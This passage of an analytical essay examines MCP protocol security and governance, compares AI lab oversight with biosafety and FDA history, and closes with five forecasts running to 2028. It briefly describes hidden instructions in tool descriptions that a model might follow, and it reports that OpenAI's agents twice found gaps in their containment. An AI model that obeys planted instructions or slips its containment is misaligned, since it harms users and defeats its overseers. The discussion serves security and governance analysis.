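In November 2025 MCP moved to a simpler approach, where a program's identity points to a published document that describes it. But the specification kept the old method as a fallback so existing software would still work. If a server has a flaw in the old method, adding the new one without removing the old leaves it open to attack. Websites similarly kept export-grade keys for too long.

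A second dispute was over who should add safeguards. In April 2026 the company OX Security reported that when MCP starts a server on a user's machine, it passes a command from a settings file to the operating system without checking it, so anyone who can change the file can run harmful code. One proposed remedy was to start only servers with a verified description. Anthropic answered that this behavior was not a flaw in MCP, because MCP is designed on the assumption that the settings are trustworthy, and that developers of the applications that use it should add the safeguards.

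Anthropic's answer is defensible, since many programs have to trust their own settings. TCP's designers could have defended its guessable starting numbers on similar grounds. In both cases, thousands of developers must each solve a problem that the protocol's designers could have solved once. The proposed remedy would also have stopped every existing server of this type from starting until its author did more work, so adopting it becomes more disruptive with every new server.

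The people who run MCP have much more power to fix it than the internet's engineers had by 1989. Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, but two lead maintainers, appointed for life, keep the final say. Eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, hold almost all the seats on the foundation's governing board, and its charter allows no more than eight members at their membership level. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block can each veto changes to the charter for the first three years.

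Bucknall and colleagues compare this unfavourably with the IETF, where a committee of ten randomly chosen participants appoints most of the leaders and ordinary participants can start a process to remove them. They also admit that concentrated power might be good for security. This seems right, because the maintainers could make the official software warn users about unverified servers, much as browsers did for unencrypted websites, without first getting hundreds of engineers to agree. But no outsider can make them do it, and their employers may not want to slow the protocol's growth.

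Even with a perfect protocol, an attacker could hide instructions in the description of a tool and a model might follow them, a problem that the internet did not have. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to phishing, but note that human gullibility changes little, while the models behind agents change every few months. An update could therefore make agents much safer or create a new weakness. They claim that the conditions for a serious security deficit in MCP are present, not that they have shown one already exists.

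### Reasons to distrust the comparison

One could reasonably object that none of these cases is much of a guide to AI. A weakened bacterium does not search for a way out of the laboratory, but OpenAI's agents have twice found gaps in the barriers around them. The NIH treated containment as a calculation about survival rates. An AI lab has to contain systems that improve with each generation, so a barrier's success last year is weak evidence that it will hold this year.

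OpenAI borrowed the idea of safety cases from older industries but doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability. The speed also differs, as the FDA took more than six years to turn its study of recalls into a rule on design, while in 2026 OpenAI went from the first signs that Astra was dangerous to its release in under a month.

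People can also choose comparisons that support the policy they already favor, citing the Asilomar conference if they want the labs to govern themselves or the Therac-25 if they want a regulator.

These objections are strong against any claim about how dangerous AI is or which safeguard will work. They are weaker against claims about how companies behave when a safety rule costs them money, because the labs have investors, rivals and lawyers, as the companies in the older cases did. The predictions below are therefore about people and institutions. If AI systems take over much of the decision-making inside labs, even these predictions will become less reliable.

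### Five predictions

Each prediction runs to the end of 2028. The percentages are rough judgments, not calculations.

1. **No US lab will release a new frontier model over a formal objection from the US government (90 per cent).** Device makers obey the FDA because it can keep their products off the market, and Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 when the Commerce Department acted. The FDA's power rests on a clear law, though, while the power over AI models rests on export controls that a court might decide do not reach this far. A lab that released a model despite an objection and kept it on sale for a month would prove the prediction wrong.

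2. **No leading lab will voluntarily stop training its most capable models for more than three months while a rival continues (85 per cent).** The 1974 pause held partly because it was short and restricted little work that anybody could sell. Lab leaders may be more frightened than the biologists were, and an accident much worse than the one at Hugging Face could change what they are willing to give up. One pause of that length, without a government order, would refute the prediction.

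3. **At least three leading labs will adopt a common written standard for monitoring their models before any two accept a joint limit on capabilities that no government requires (75 per cent).** Biologists readily agreed not to make mirror organisms, which few of them needed, but still disagree about mirror ribosomes, which some want. Monitoring is similarly cheap for a lab that already does it, as OpenAI does for all internal use of its models with tools. The antitrust suit could discourage even a monitoring standard, or shared fear could make a costly limit acceptable. The prediction fails if the limit comes first, or if there is no common standard by the deadline.

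4. **When a lab's staff next knowingly break its published safety rules, the public will first hear of it from a journalist, a leak or an outside investigator (65 per cent).** Reporters exposed both the insulin researchers' breach and the birth of the edited twins. AI research leaves far more detailed records than a flask of bacteria, and OpenAI lets any employee propose an incident for publication, so a lab might report itself first. That would count against the prediction. If no such breach becomes public, nobody will be able to say whether the prediction was right or the breach stayed hidden.

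5. **At least a quarter of public MCP servers with OAuth access control will still accept the old registration method (70 per cent).** The internet's history suggests this, since only about half of users had moved to IPv6 after 28 years. But MCP has a few powerful maintainers who could drop the old method from the official software, and AI agents can now do much of the tedious work of updating servers, which no one could say of the engineers who had to install DNSSEC. A survey that found the old method on fewer than a quarter of these servers would show that retrofitting has become easier than it used to be.
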